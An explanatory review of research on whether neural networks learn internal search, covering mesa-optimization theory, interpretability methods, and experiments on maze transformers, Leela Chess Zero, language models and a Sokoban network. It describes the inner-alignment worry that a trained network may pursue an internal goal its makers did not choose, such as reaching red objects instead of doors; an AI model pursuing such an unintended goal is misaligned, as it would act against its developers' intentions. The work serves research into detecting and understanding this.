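# The search for internal search in neural networks

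## What internal search means and how researchers proposed to find it

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of numbers called weights. Engineers choose a training objective, such as predicting the next word or winning a game, and a training algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time until the network scores well. The trained network often works, but it comes with no description of how. A chess network that plays a strong move may have learned rules of thumb about promising positions, or it may have learned to run through several possible moves, score where each one leads and pick the best, as conventional chess programs do. Internal search is a computation inside a trained network that considers several candidate actions or plans, evaluates them and selects one.

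Alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend, worry that a network could end up searching for something its makers did not choose. From 2022 on, a group of them, writing mostly on the forums LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, tried to find such searches inside real networks. To do that, they had to decide what would count as finding one, which proved difficult.

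### The 2019 definition

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, defined an optimizer as a system that internally searches through a space of possibilities (outputs, plans, strategies) for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Later writers kept returning to this definition. Behaviour alone doesn't make a system an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it runs no algorithm; the person who designed it did the optimizing. Most image classifiers aren't optimizers either, although training optimized them to make few errors.

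Training algorithms are optimizers by this definition, since they search through possible weights. If training produces a network that also searches, the network is a second optimizer, which Hubinger and colleagues call a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below". The term refers to the whole network and the kind of algorithm it runs, not to a small agent inside it.

No one writes the mesa-optimizer's objective directly, and training compares networks only by their outputs, so it can produce any internal objective that yields good outputs on the training examples. Suppose a network learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The objectives "reach a door" and "reach something red" get the same reward, and they lead to different behavior only when the network encounters a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. More informative training data doesn't always help. If pressing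 a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and the reward depends on the lamp, the delay is enough in principle to tell that the lamp matters and not the button. But a network that maximizes button presses behaves exactly like one that maximizes light, so training doesn't favor either objective.

A substitute goal can also take less computation to pursue. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later, while a child who dislikes pain can avoid stubbing its toe without that calculation. The inner alignment problem is making a network's internal goal match its training goal, and the outer alignment problem is choosing the right training goal.

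### A maze with 1,024 routes

Suppose every route through a maze passes ten forks, each with a left and a right branch, and only one route reaches the exit. There are 2^10 = 1,024 routes, and each correct turn halves the number remaining, so finding the right route takes ten halvings, or 10 bits of selection. Hubinger and colleagues also measure optimization in bits, and much of their argument concerns whether the halving happens during training or later, while the network runs.

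A look-up table is worked out entirely in training. It stores the ten turns for this maze and takes almost no computation to run, but it is useless in a different maze. A heuristic is a learned rule that yields a good answer without comparing alternatives, such as "if the exit lies to the left, turn left; otherwise turn right". It carries over to new mazes, but not reliably. If the rule is right 90 percent of the time, it gets through all ten forks with probability 0.9^10, or about 35 percent. A search traces a route, checks whether it ends at the exit, and tries another if it doesn't. In the worst case it traces all 1,024 routes, but it solves every maze of this kind, including ones that never came up in training.

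Hubinger and colleagues give a toy model of when training would favour the search. Let P be the bits of selection that training can supply, N the number of different task instances, and f(x) the bits that training must spend to find a network that supplies x bits itself at run time. Each instance then gets

(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total. Building the search costs each instance f(x)/N bits and gives it x, so search pays once N exceeds f(x)/x. If a solver that supplies 10 bits costs 5,000 bits to find (an invented figure), it wins as soon as there are more than 500 mazes. The model assumes that every instance needs a completely different policy, and the heuristic above shows how a real task can break that assumption: one crude rule helps in all the mazes at once. Its inventors call it a toy for this sort of reason. They also point out that a general maze-solver has a shorter description than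 the list of turns for one very long maze, which matters if training leans towards simple programs. Pressure to compute quickly pushes the other way, towards heuristics.

The 2019 definition covers only selection, one of the two clusters into which Demski (2019) divided optimization in *Selection vs Control*. A selection process can try any candidate, get a score, and try again, and only its final output matters. A control process gets a single path through the world, so every step counts. Demski's main example of control is a heat-seeking missile, which steers by its sensors and can't retry its flight. Tracing routes on a map of the maze is selection, while walking in and turning towards the exit is control. Demski doubted that leaving control out of the definition was obviously right, because a powerful controller that does no search might still cause severe harm, though it wouldn't plan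 a betrayal in advance.

Selection and control can also each contain the other. A chess program is a controller, since every move in the real game counts, but it uses selection to choose its moves. A clever search has to decide which candidate to score next and can't recover wasted effort, so it faces a control problem. Demski came to suspect that the distinction is more between ways of analysing a system than between kinds of system. If so, researchers who examine a network's internals shouldn't expect to find that it is clearly one kind or the other.

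### What a learned search might look like

Nicholas Kees Dupuis (writing as NicholasKees) and the pseudonymous janus, two researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture, asked in *Searching for Search* (2022) what one would expect to see inside a network that searches. Familiar search algorithms generate candidates, evaluate them, and use the scores to narrow the options. But people seldom search that way, and a network might not either. The two researchers therefore turned to a more general description, in which a process that finds one solution among 2^N candidates has done N bits of optimization, and one can ask where those bits came from.

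A better description of the problem can make search more efficient. Chess masters remember a common group of pawns as a single unit, which helps them memorize positions from real games but not random arrangements of pieces. Their concepts leave out arrangements that hardly ever occur, so good moves make up a larger share of a smaller space. A network that compresses its problem in this way will represent the candidates it considers in its own encoding. That encoding becomes harder to distinguish from noise as compression increases, because fewer regularities remain.

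Other bits can come from constraints. Suppose the route out of the maze has to cross a certain bridge just after the fifth fork. There are 32 ways to go before the bridge and 32 ways to go after it, so a solver has 64 half-routes to check instead of 1,024 full ones. A threat in chess is a similar bottleneck, because any successful plan has to deal with it. Some constraints hold for many goals. Almost any long trip, for example, involves booking a flight and getting to the airport. A network that works on constraints may represent bridges and threats but never a complete route, so an experimenter who looks for complete routes may find nothing.

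NicholasKees and janus were most concerned with general-purpose search, which can take on a new problem and break it into parts while it runs. Such a search has to receive its goal as an input, as the standard route-finding algorithm A* receives a destination, rather than have one goal built in throughout. Even training on a single goal might produce this layout, since each subproblem ("get to the bridge") has its own target. Researchers could then look separately for a search module and for whatever supplies its goal. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, had proposed changing that goal while leaving the search intact. But nobody knew what form a goal would take inside a learned search, and it might not resemble A*'s coordinate or a chess program's scoring function.

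The network's design further limits what kind of search it could run. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, passes its input up through a fixed stack of layers. Information moves only upward during a forward pass, which is one run from input to output, so the number of layers caps the number of sequential steps. An algorithm that traces 1,024 routes one by one won't fit in a few dozen layers, however short its code. The layers also don't share weights. A hand-written search can call the same scoring function thousands of times, but a transformer has to learn a separate copy for each layer in which it scores anything. Any search within these limits would have to be shallow and do much of its work in parallel. NicholasKees and janus speculated about one form such a search might take. Transformers seem to reach a tentative answer in early layers and refine it later,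 so perhaps the tentative answer exposes a constraint, which improves the answer, and so on up the stack. They also said there might be no search at all, only "a giant bag of heuristics".

These limits apply to one forward pass. A language model that writes out its reasoning feeds each new word back in as input, so it can list and compare options for as long as it keeps writing. Researchers were looking for search hidden inside the network, which is much harder to spot than search written out in text.

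### Probes, patches and their traps

A table, a rule and a search can all produce the same ten turns, so researchers can't tell from outputs alone which one a network uses. They have to examine its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input, and they have three basic tools for doing so.

A probe is a small model trained to predict one piece of information from a network's activations. A researcher runs the network on many mazes, records the activations at some layer, and labels each record with the fact of interest, such as whether the correct first turn is left. The researcher then fits the probe, a simple classifier, to predict the label from the activations. If the probe does well on mazes that weren't used to train it, that layer's activations contain the information in some form.

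Activation patching intervenes in the model's computation. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) give an example about landmarks. Researchers run a language model on "The Louvre is in" and save its activations. They then run it on "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one component's activations with the saved ones. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that component carries information about the landmark. They repeat this for the other components. The method is precise because the two prompts differ only in the landmark. Ablation is less precise. It switches a component off by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and if the output gets worse, the component might have mattered for the landmark, for the grammar or for the fact that the sentence is in English. Ablation can also make a component look less important than it is,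 because backup components may take over when it is switched off. In one measurement that Heimersheim and Nanda describe, backup components compensated for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

NicholasKees and janus had warned about probes in particular. Other researchers had trained probes on AlphaZero, a chess-playing network, and could predict "king safety" from its activations. But king safety correlates with other things, such as how many pieces are left on the board, and the probe may have picked up one of those. Even a perfect probe can detect information that the network never uses. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that adds three numbers i, j and k. One internal unit holds i + j, another holds k, and a third holds i + j + k. The output depends only on the third unit, so removing the other two doesn't change it. Yet a probe can read i + j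 off the first unit without error, which wrongly suggests that the network adds i and j first and then adds k.

It is now standard advice to use probes to suggest hypotheses and then test them with interventions such as patching, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. They also recommend training the same kind of probe on random labels, because if it does nearly as well on those, the original result may be due to the probe's flexibility.

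Interventions are also difficult, because concepts in a network are interconnected. NicholasKees and janus doubted that anyone could make a chess network treat the king as safe without disturbing much else.

Their last warning seems the most important one for this subject. An experiment often tests something narrower than the hypothesis behind it. For example, a researcher who wants to know whether a network proposes candidates may test only whether it proposes them in a format that a linear probe can read. A negative result is then little evidence against the original hypothesis. In the maze example, a probe for complete routes would fail on a network that searches using bridges, just as it would on a network that doesn't search at all.

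They suggested building instruments that measure many things at once instead of testing one hypothesis at a time. They called this "firehose interpretability" and compared it to the invention of the microscope. It might even help identify causes. A correlation between two quantities doesn't show which one causes the other, but further measurements can rule out some explanations. For example, if A and B each correlate with C but not with each other, C is probably not their common cause. Such tools barely existed in 2022. Barez and colleagues describe several that have appeared since, including sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many more readable features, and Circuit Tracer, which draws a graph of how such features influence one another on a single prompt. The graphs come from an approximate copy of the network and may capture only part of what the network does.

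### Is search the right thing to look for?

*Searching for Searching for Search* (Hudson, 2024), a reply written mostly in 2022, argues that better instruments don't help much if nobody can say what to look for in the readings. Rubi Hudson compares three methods of search. One generates random options and keeps the best, another repeatedly modifies a single option, and binary search starts with all the options and discards half at each step. These methods differ in what they start with, what they keep track of, and how they update. A search can also run over actions, outcomes, or points in between, such as the chokepoints of a maze. To cover all of these cases, Hudson defines search roughly as a process that generates sets of options, uses them to generate new sets, and stops when it has settled on one action. Hudson considers this definition useless because it gives an experimenter nothing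 definite to check for.

Each junction in the maze has only one way in, so a program can start at the exit and walk back to the entrance in ten steps. This method works in every such maze, even if the exit moves, and never compares two routes. Whether it counts as search depends on the definition.

A narrow definition, such as one specific algorithm, may exclude too much. A network with limited serial steps will probably approximate search with many heuristics, which together may not resemble any algorithm a person would write. Hudson's other objection is more serious because it concerns the purpose of finding the search, which was to identify the network's goal. Many procedures that count as search have no consistent overall objective, so a researcher could find one and still learn little about what the network is optimizing for.

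Hudson's fallback was to look for ten parts of a search: generating, eliminating, evaluating, comparing, modifying, merging, splitting, thinking, rearranging and selecting. "Evaluating", which means assigning scores to options, is far easier to define than "search", and finding one part would help researchers look for the others. They could also follow the parts through training to see when they begin to fit together. Some of the parts overlap, since merging two options is equivalent to modifying one and eliminating the other. By 2024 Hudson was less enthusiastic about the idea, seeing it as a way to reduce the difficulties, and thought the whole direction might not be worth pursuing.

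That seems too pessimistic for small, closed tasks. In a maze, an experimenter can list every route in advance, then test whether the network represents the wrong routes, whether it scores them, and whether changing a score changes the route it takes. A yes to all three would be good evidence of comparison, however one defines it. Nobody can write such a list for a language model answering an open question, and Hudson's objection is strongest there.

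In *Clarifying mesa-optimization*, Hobbhahn and Peigné (2023) expected networks to contain a messy mix of heuristics and bits of search, rather than the separate "optimizer module" that researchers were picturing. They compared this to a chess grandmaster with one second to move, who relies on heuristics shaped by years of slower calculation instead of running a tree search. A network that used its n layers for n steps of tidy search would probably play worse than one that used them for good heuristics. On this view, mesa-optimization comes in degrees and grows as models improve, rather than switching on at a particular moment. That would give researchers more time to study it, but it would also make findings from toy networks harder to apply to large ones.

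Unusually for this debate, they made falsifiable predictions. They predicted that a network trained on the knapsack problem (choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit) would not rediscover either of the textbook algorithms for it, and they expected the same of networks that solve mazes or play chess. They also predicted that a language model would use different internal machinery for chess and for Go, although one search algorithm could handle both. One commenter disagreed and expected a network with enough layers to learn the textbook knapsack method. An author replied that such a result would change their view considerably. Another commenter pointed to transformers that, given a few examples in their input, match the results of thousands of steps of gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, which suggests that these transformers run some iterative process internally.

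Hobbhahn and Peigné limited their case to networks that, like transformers, can't apply the same module repeatedly within a forward pass. They wrote that all of the arguments would need rethinking for networks with more recurrence.

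## Transformers that solve mazes, play chess and write text

Hobbhahn and Peigné predicted that networks trained on mazes or chess would not rediscover textbook search algorithms. Other researchers have since looked inside transformers trained on each task. The chess work has produced the best evidence of internal search so far, and the longest debate about what that evidence means.

### Mazes written as lists

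In 2023 a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, trained small transformers to find the shortest path through a maze. The input is a randomly ordered list of connections between squares, such as (0,0) to (0,1), followed by a start square and a target square. A wall is a connection missing from the list. Every square has its own token, the unit of text that a language model reads and writes. Nothing in the token for (0,0) marks it as a neighbour of (0,1), so the network has to learn the geometry along with the task.

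The team wrote down its hypotheses before it had results. The network might memorize mazes or rely on heuristics. If it searched, it might discard dead ends, extend several paths in parallel or look for bottlenecks. The planned tests included larger mazes, mazes with loops, a probe for whether a square lies on the remaining path, and eventually an attempt to change the target inside the network. The team thought it fairly plausible that it would find no systematic search.

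Its first paper, *Structured World Representations in Maze-Solving Transformers* (Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues, 2023), looked for a map of the maze in the activations at a single token, the marker that opens the path. The researchers trained a probe for every possible wall, and in their best network the probes could reconstruct most of the maze from that token. In a smaller network they found an attention head (a component that moves information between positions in the input) that mostly picked out squares one open step away from the current one. This evidence was largely correlational. On six-by-six mazes, the best network reached the target 99.2 percent of the time but avoided crossing walls only 84 percent of the time.

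Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, showed that such maps affect the route. In two larger networks, they used sparse autoencoders to find features for individual connections in the maze. When they switched on the feature for a connection that wasn't in the input, the network often drew a path through the wall. Switching features off worked less well. In one of the networks it never worked, because the test mazes had more connections than that network could handle.

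But a network's having a map of the maze doesn't show that it searches, because a program that walks back from the exit needs the same map as one that tries every route. Neither paper traced how the networks get from the map to the path, and neither showed a search algorithm.

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) reported a different kind of mesa-optimizer in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*. They trained transformers to continue synthetic number sequences and found that the layers fit a small model to the numbers so far, using a form of gradient descent within the forward pass. This process minimizes prediction error and doesn't choose between actions. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) call this kind of learning "algorithmically quite distinct" from the look-ahead they studied.

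### Three experiments on Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that normally combines a neural network with an explicit tree search. Jenner and colleagues studied the network alone, which picks a move in one forward pass and still has a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Its developers had trained it on the results of tree searches run with an earlier network, so training rewarded it for reproducing in 15 layers what a search had found in many steps. The network is also convenient to inspect because it is a transformer with one position for each of the 64 squares, and it tends to store information about a move on the squares involved in that move.

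Many chess positions need no calculation, so the team started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a known best continuation, and discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve. They also discarded the ones Leela got wrong, because they wouldn't have known which continuation to look for. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook goes to h4 with checkmate. The team counted each side's moves separately, so the rook move is the third. If Leela looks ahead, information on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

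They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle they made a small change to the board, such as adding a piece, that strongly affected Leela's answer but barely affected the weaker network's. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle while overwriting one square's activations in one layer with those from the altered board. In the middle layers, overwriting the square where the third move lands had an unusually large effect. In layer 10, it lowered the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a 50 percent probability into 13 percent. Of the 61 squares other than this one, the altered square and the landing square of White's first move, the most influential lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to turn 50 percent into about 37.

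If the third move affects the first, information has to travel between their squares, and one attention head in layer 12 seems to carry it. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Zeroing only the weight that connects the third move's landing square to the first move's cut the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. Zeroing the other 4,095 together had a much smaller effect.

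Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. The team identified 22 for knights, 27 for bishops and 29 for rooks. A rook head could help to work out what a rook on h4 would attack. To test this, the team took puzzles with continuations longer than three moves and blocked information from leaving the third move's landing square through the heads for the piece that had moved there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60 percent of these puzzles. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect.

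They trained a probe to predict the third move from Leela's activations. It reached 92 percent accuracy after layer 12, while the same kind of probe on a copy of Leela with random weights reached 15 percent.

The probe alone would be weak evidence, and a patch can do damage for reasons unrelated to future moves, but it would be odd for both to point to the same square by accident. The puzzles are a favourable sample, however. Many involve sacrifices, and the first two moves land on the same square in 83 percent of the puzzles, compared with 47 percent before filtering. The effects are weaker in the other puzzles. In an interview with Daniel Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), Jenner said that the effects were large where they appeared but that some puzzles showed none.

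### One line of play or several

Jenner was careful to call this look-ahead, not search. In a forum post with the same title as the paper, Jenner explained that the experiments followed a single best line of play and didn't test whether Leela compares it with others. A network might examine one promising line and, if it looked bad, fall back on a safe move it hadn't examined, which would be look-ahead but arguably not search.

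Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines. The most direct evidence is an unpublished trial he described to Filan, using puzzles in which two different first moves led to checkmate. Leela still evaluated the position as winning when the team intervened on one of those moves, but not when they intervened on both. A network that evaluates both options and keeps the better result would be expected to behave this way, but the team tried only a few positions and never turned the trial into a systematic experiment.

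### Calculation or pattern recognition?

A commenter on Jenner's post, who writes as p.b., thought that even "look-ahead" was too strong a term. A network could learn from examples that moving a knight to g6 is often strong when the enemy king is on h8 and a rook can reach the h-file. It could then learn exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the mate. Its choice of move would still depend on whether the rook can use h4, so patching h4 would hurt its performance too. It would differ from a network with a general look-ahead algorithm only on combinations unlike any in training, which its learned patterns wouldn't solve.

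Jenner thought networks lie on a continuum rather than falling into two kinds. A learned rule might cover only rook mates on h4, rook mates anywhere on the h-file, all rook mates, or bishop mates as well. Jenner placed Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because its attention heads seemed to do the same job in a wide range of positions.

In September 2024 p.b. tried a different test, using Leela's second output, which estimates the chances of a win, draw or loss. If Leela chooses a move because it has found a forced checkmate, that output should show a high chance of winning. p.b. collected composed chess problems, which differ from the games Leela trained on, and narrowed them down to 1,895 with only one winning move. Leela got the first move right in just over half of them.

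Leela solved deep mates more often than shallow ones, whereas people and conventional engines find deep mates harder. p.b. suggested shallow problems probably have more surprising first moves. Leela's predicted winning chance was around 40 percent for the mates it solved, regardless of depth, and around 30 percent for the ones it missed. When White was far behind in material, the estimate dropped to about zero, even in puzzles where Leela had picked the winning move.

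p.b. concluded that deliberate calculation couldn't account for a substantial part of Leela's skill, but conceded that the results also fit a mixture in which pattern recognition does most of the work and look-ahead occasionally helps. Jenner replied that the problems were probably so hard that Leela often got the first move right by luck, because the move happened to look natural. Filtering with the weaker network was meant to remove such cases. p.b. had considered the same filter but expected critics to say that it selected puzzles transformers are bad at.

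By the end, Jenner and p.b. disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Jenner thought it quite plausible that only a small part of Leela's strength comes from look-ahead, and expected most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. p.b.'s results make it unlikely that Leela reliably calculates to the end of a line and evaluates the final position. But they don't explain away the patching results, which come from different puzzles.

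### Solutions that get lost

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025, revised 2026), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found that Leela can also work out the solution to a puzzle and then not play it. They fed the activations from each layer into Leela's output stage to see which move it would choose if the later layers contributed nothing. In many puzzles, the correct move ranked first at a middle layer but not in the final output.

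Using the same filters as Jenner's team, they collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the look-ahead experiments on them, with similar results. The third move's landing square and the single attention weight in layer 12 were both unusually important. A probe predicted the third move with up to 79 percent accuracy, compared with 90 percent on solved puzzles. Leela was apparently still looking ahead on these puzzles, even though it chose the wrong move.

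The correct line involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of these puzzles, and in 68 percent Leela chose a quiet move instead of a forcing one. But when Sandmann and colleagues gave Leela the positions that would follow, its estimate of the winning chances was higher after the correct move in 97 percent of cases. A one-move search using that estimate would have fixed most of the errors. The training objective doesn't explain the errors either, because the kind of tree search that supplies Leela's training targets put an average of 93 percent of its visits on the correct move.

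They suspected a learned bias towards safe play, because the later layers gave more weight to protecting the king and reducing the opponent's threats. To test this, they used ordinary positions to find the change in activations that would make Leela put more weight on reducing threats, then shifted the activations in layer 13 in the opposite direction. With this change, Leela solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 that it had previously failed and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

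This is good evidence that the bias contributes to the errors. But with the same push, Leela also solved about a third of the puzzles in the separate set that it hadn't solved at any layer. Some of the improvement may therefore come from making Leela play more boldly on puzzles that reward bold play, rather than from recovering a solution it had already found. Either way, heuristics can still override the result of look-ahead, which is close to the messy mixture Hobbhahn and Peigné had expected. Finding look-ahead in a network therefore isn't enough to predict what the network will do.

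### Planning a word in advance

Language models are harder to study because there is rarely one correct continuation. In an informal test posted on a forum in 2024, GPT-4-turbo had to pick the item with the highest value from a short list. It did best when it could write out its reasoning, and it failed when the instructions came after the list and it had to answer immediately from memory. That model is long outdated, and the test examined only its answers.

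Later work has looked inside language models for representations of words they have yet to write. In 2025 Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet whose first line ends in "grab it". They found a feature for "rabbit" that influenced both the final word of the second line and the words leading up to it.

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) built on this result to define planning by two conditions. A model must represent a future word in a way that causes it to write that word later (forward planning), and the same representation must cause it to write a suitable lead-up to the word (backward planning). A model might represent "Austin" while reading "The capital of Texas", but that representation wouldn't normally be why it writes "is" next, so it would meet only the forward condition.

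They tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The next word should be "an" because "accountant" comes after it. The two smallest models always chose "a", and only the largest reliably chose "an" when it was correct. Features for "accountant" were active before the article appeared. Setting such features to zero made "an" less likely, and amplifying them fixed many errors, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. These interventions barely affected sentences where "a" was correct, probably because the models write "a" by default.

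Results were weaker for rhymes, which require planning over a longer distance. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme sound with those for another at the end of the first line, the larger models switched to the new rhyme up to about 40 percent of the time. To check for backward planning, they removed the last word of the second line and had the altered model supply it. The model produced the new rhyme about as often when the unaltered model had written the rest of the line, so the altered model's own lines didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better. In most cases, the larger models seemed to start the line with little planning and retrieve the rhyme sound near the end. In the 14-billion-parameter model, a feature for a particular word was sometimes active a little earlier, in time for the model to set up a phrase such as "in the night".

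*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) also used couplets, to test whether Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion parameters use rhyme information stored at the line break, before the second line begins. In the largest model of each family, probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word well. The researchers then patched in activations from a prompt with a different rhyme, for example putting those from a line ending in "fear" into a prompt whose line ended in "fright".

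Only Gemma-3-27B responded strongly to a patch at the line break, switching to the new rhyme in up to 63 percent of completions. That figure is rough because it comes from five pairs of prompts, but the contrast with the other models is clear. They barely responded to a patch there, although most switched rhymes when Ma and Rui patched the last word of the first line instead. In Gemma, five attention heads carried most of the information from that word to the line break. The line break in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B also contained rhyme information, but those models hardly used it.

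Ma and Rui call a location a causally active planning site if changing its activations redirects the rhyme. This criterion resembles Hanna and Ameisen's forward condition, but it doesn't test whether the rest of the line leads up to the rhyme. The rhyme sound also comes from a word already in the prompt and allows many endings, so it may be closer to a constraint than a plan. Neither paper tested whether a model compares several possible endings before choosing one, which internal search would require.

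Hanna and Ameisen suggest that ordinary language-model training does little to encourage planning. During training, the model always receives the correct previous words, even if it would have written "a" where "an" belonged, so it never has to continue from its own mistakes. In reinforcement learning on text the model has written itself, it does have to, and they think this may encourage planning more strongly.

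## A recurrent network that plans in Sokoban

Hobbhahn and Peigné's argument against tidy search did not cover networks that can apply the same module repeatedly within a forward pass. One such network plays Sokoban, a puzzle game about pushing boxes. Researchers have read the network's plans, changed them, and found the weights that add one route for a box to a plan and remove another. One team concluded that the network is a mesa-optimizer.

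### The game and the network

A Sokoban level is a grid of floor and walls with four boxes and four target squares. The player moves up, down, left or right and has to push every box onto a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so a box in a corner stays there, and a single push can make the level unsolvable.

Guez, Mirza and colleagues at DeepMind designed the network, which they called a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), and described it in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019). They trained it by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), without giving it a model of the game or a search algorithm. They didn't release the trained network, so the AI safety organization FAR.AI later trained and published its own copy. In FAR.AI's training, the network gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target, and lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for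 every step. The copy has about 1.3 million parameters, roughly a hundredth as many as the smallest GPT-2 language model.

The network's working memory consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, divided into three layers of 32. Each channel has one number for each square of the board. A layer updates a square's numbers using information from that square and its immediate neighbours, with the same weights everywhere on the board. The network runs through its three layers three times before each move, and researchers call each run a tick. It also carries its numbers over to the next move, so it can continue an unfinished calculation.

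This design suits planning because a route can grow one square at a time. A box that moves down always ends up one square lower, wherever it is on the board, and the network has to learn this only once. A transformer would have to learn it again in every layer that used it. Still, repetition within a move isn't essential. Guez and colleagues also trained a version with nine different layers that ran once per move and, like the repeating version, carried its numbers over between moves. It learned more slowly at first but eventually solved 94 percent of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 91.5 percent for the repeating version.

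### More time to think

Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour. They expected a planner to cope with unfamiliar levels, learn from little data and do better with more time. Their network solved 99 percent of test levels, and its performance fell by only 3.5 percent when they raised the number of boxes from four to seven. To test the effect of time, they held the player still for up to ten steps at the start of a level while the network kept computing. The extra steps improved performance on medium-difficulty levels by about 5 percent.

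FAR.AI's copy behaves the same way. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that six of these "thinking steps" raised its success rate by 4.7 percent. In the levels that it solved only with extra thinking time, it had pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time, which could block the other boxes. Since every step lowers the score, a hasty strategy that sometimes fails may still score well overall.

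*Pacing Outside the Box* (2024) found that on harder levels the network often walks the player in cycles before attempting a solution. When the researchers gave it thinking steps at the start, 75 percent of the cycles in the first five steps disappeared. They also retrained the network with an extra action, standing still, which was penalized less than moving. The retrained network spent as many steps in cycles as before, but stood still for more of them. This suggests that the network paces to gain thinking time and that where the player walks doesn't matter.

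A commenter on the team's announcement asked how anyone could tell whether the network used this time to plan. It might instead be extracting more complex features from the current board, as a deeper network without recurrence would. Extra computation would help in either case, so behaviour alone can't show which explanation is right.

### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained their own DRC. They then trained probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the player would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Either answer could be "never". Each probe received only the activations at the square in question, and similar probes given the raw board instead did much worse. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

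The team then gave the network five thinking steps, or 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the arrows became better predictions of the network's later moves. This partly answers the commenter, because the extra computation improves a representation of future moves. Those features would amount to a plan even if one called the process feature extraction.

A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also tried to change the plan. They built levels with a short route, which the network would normally choose, and a long one. They then altered the network's activations by adding the probe's pattern for "never" along the short route and its pattern for an arrow at the start of the long one. When they did this in the last layer, the player took the long route in 98.8 percent of the levels designed to test the player's route, and the box took it in 80.6 percent of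 the levels designed to test a box's route. With patterns from untrained probes, the figures were 27.8 and 4.1 percent.

The arrows seemed to spread forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, as in bidirectional search, with several routes growing at once. Sometimes the network formed an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one because the first was blocked. Bush and colleagues considered evaluation a necessary part of planning, but their only evidence that the network evaluated its plans was examples like these.

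In a later version of their 2024 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues reported that their probes predicted the movements of boxes up to 50 steps ahead with over 90 percent accuracy. But they looked for a representation of how good each plan was and found none, and they found no evidence that the network held several plans at once. The benefit of thinking time also didn't rise with the number of positions that the A* algorithm had to examine in a level. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network didn't search.

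The network's plans have proved easier to discover than how it builds them. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and the question that Bush and colleagues had asked, but not their results. The agents rediscovered 75.8 percent of the findings on average. They did best at finding what the network represents, but missed its bidirectional planning.

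### How one route beats another

FAR.AI's researchers then turned from probes to the weights. In *Interpreting learned search*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels and classified 59 as path channels, which store future moves. In a path channel for pushing boxes down, for example, a high number on a square means that a box there will be pushed down. High numbers on a series of squares make up a route. Some channels cover roughly the next ten steps and others cover later ones, so the network can plan for two boxes to cross the same square in different directions at different times.

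One test level has a single box and a target below it and to the right. The network chooses between two equally good routes for the box, down and then right or right and then down.

1. The first weights to process the board mark a few squares leading away from the box and a few leading back from the target. Parts of both routes are visible by the second tick, and the "down" and "right" channels have similar values at the box's square.

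2. Other weights extend these fragments. One set copies a high value to the next square in the same direction, and a weaker set starts a turn by passing the value to a channel for another direction. Routes therefore tend to run straight for as long as they can. Forward extension starts at the box and backward extension at the target, until the two meet. Walls and targets contribute negative values that stop a route from running past them.

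3. At each square, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another. The "down" channel reinforces itself slightly more strongly than the "right" channel does, so it pulls ahead. By the end of the second step, "down" has won at the box's square, and the other route fades.

A small lead can grow into a clear choice, as an invented example shows. Suppose the "down" channel starts at 0.52 and the "right" channel at 0.50, and each update adds half of a channel's own value and subtracts half of the other's. The sum stays the same, but the gap doubles with each update. After five updates, "down" is at 0.83 and "right" is at 0.19. The network's real update is more complicated but has the same effect.

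When the researchers set the weights connecting the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active. This result is much better evidence of competition than a plan that changes over time, because it shows two candidate routes active at once and identifies the connections that eliminate one of them.

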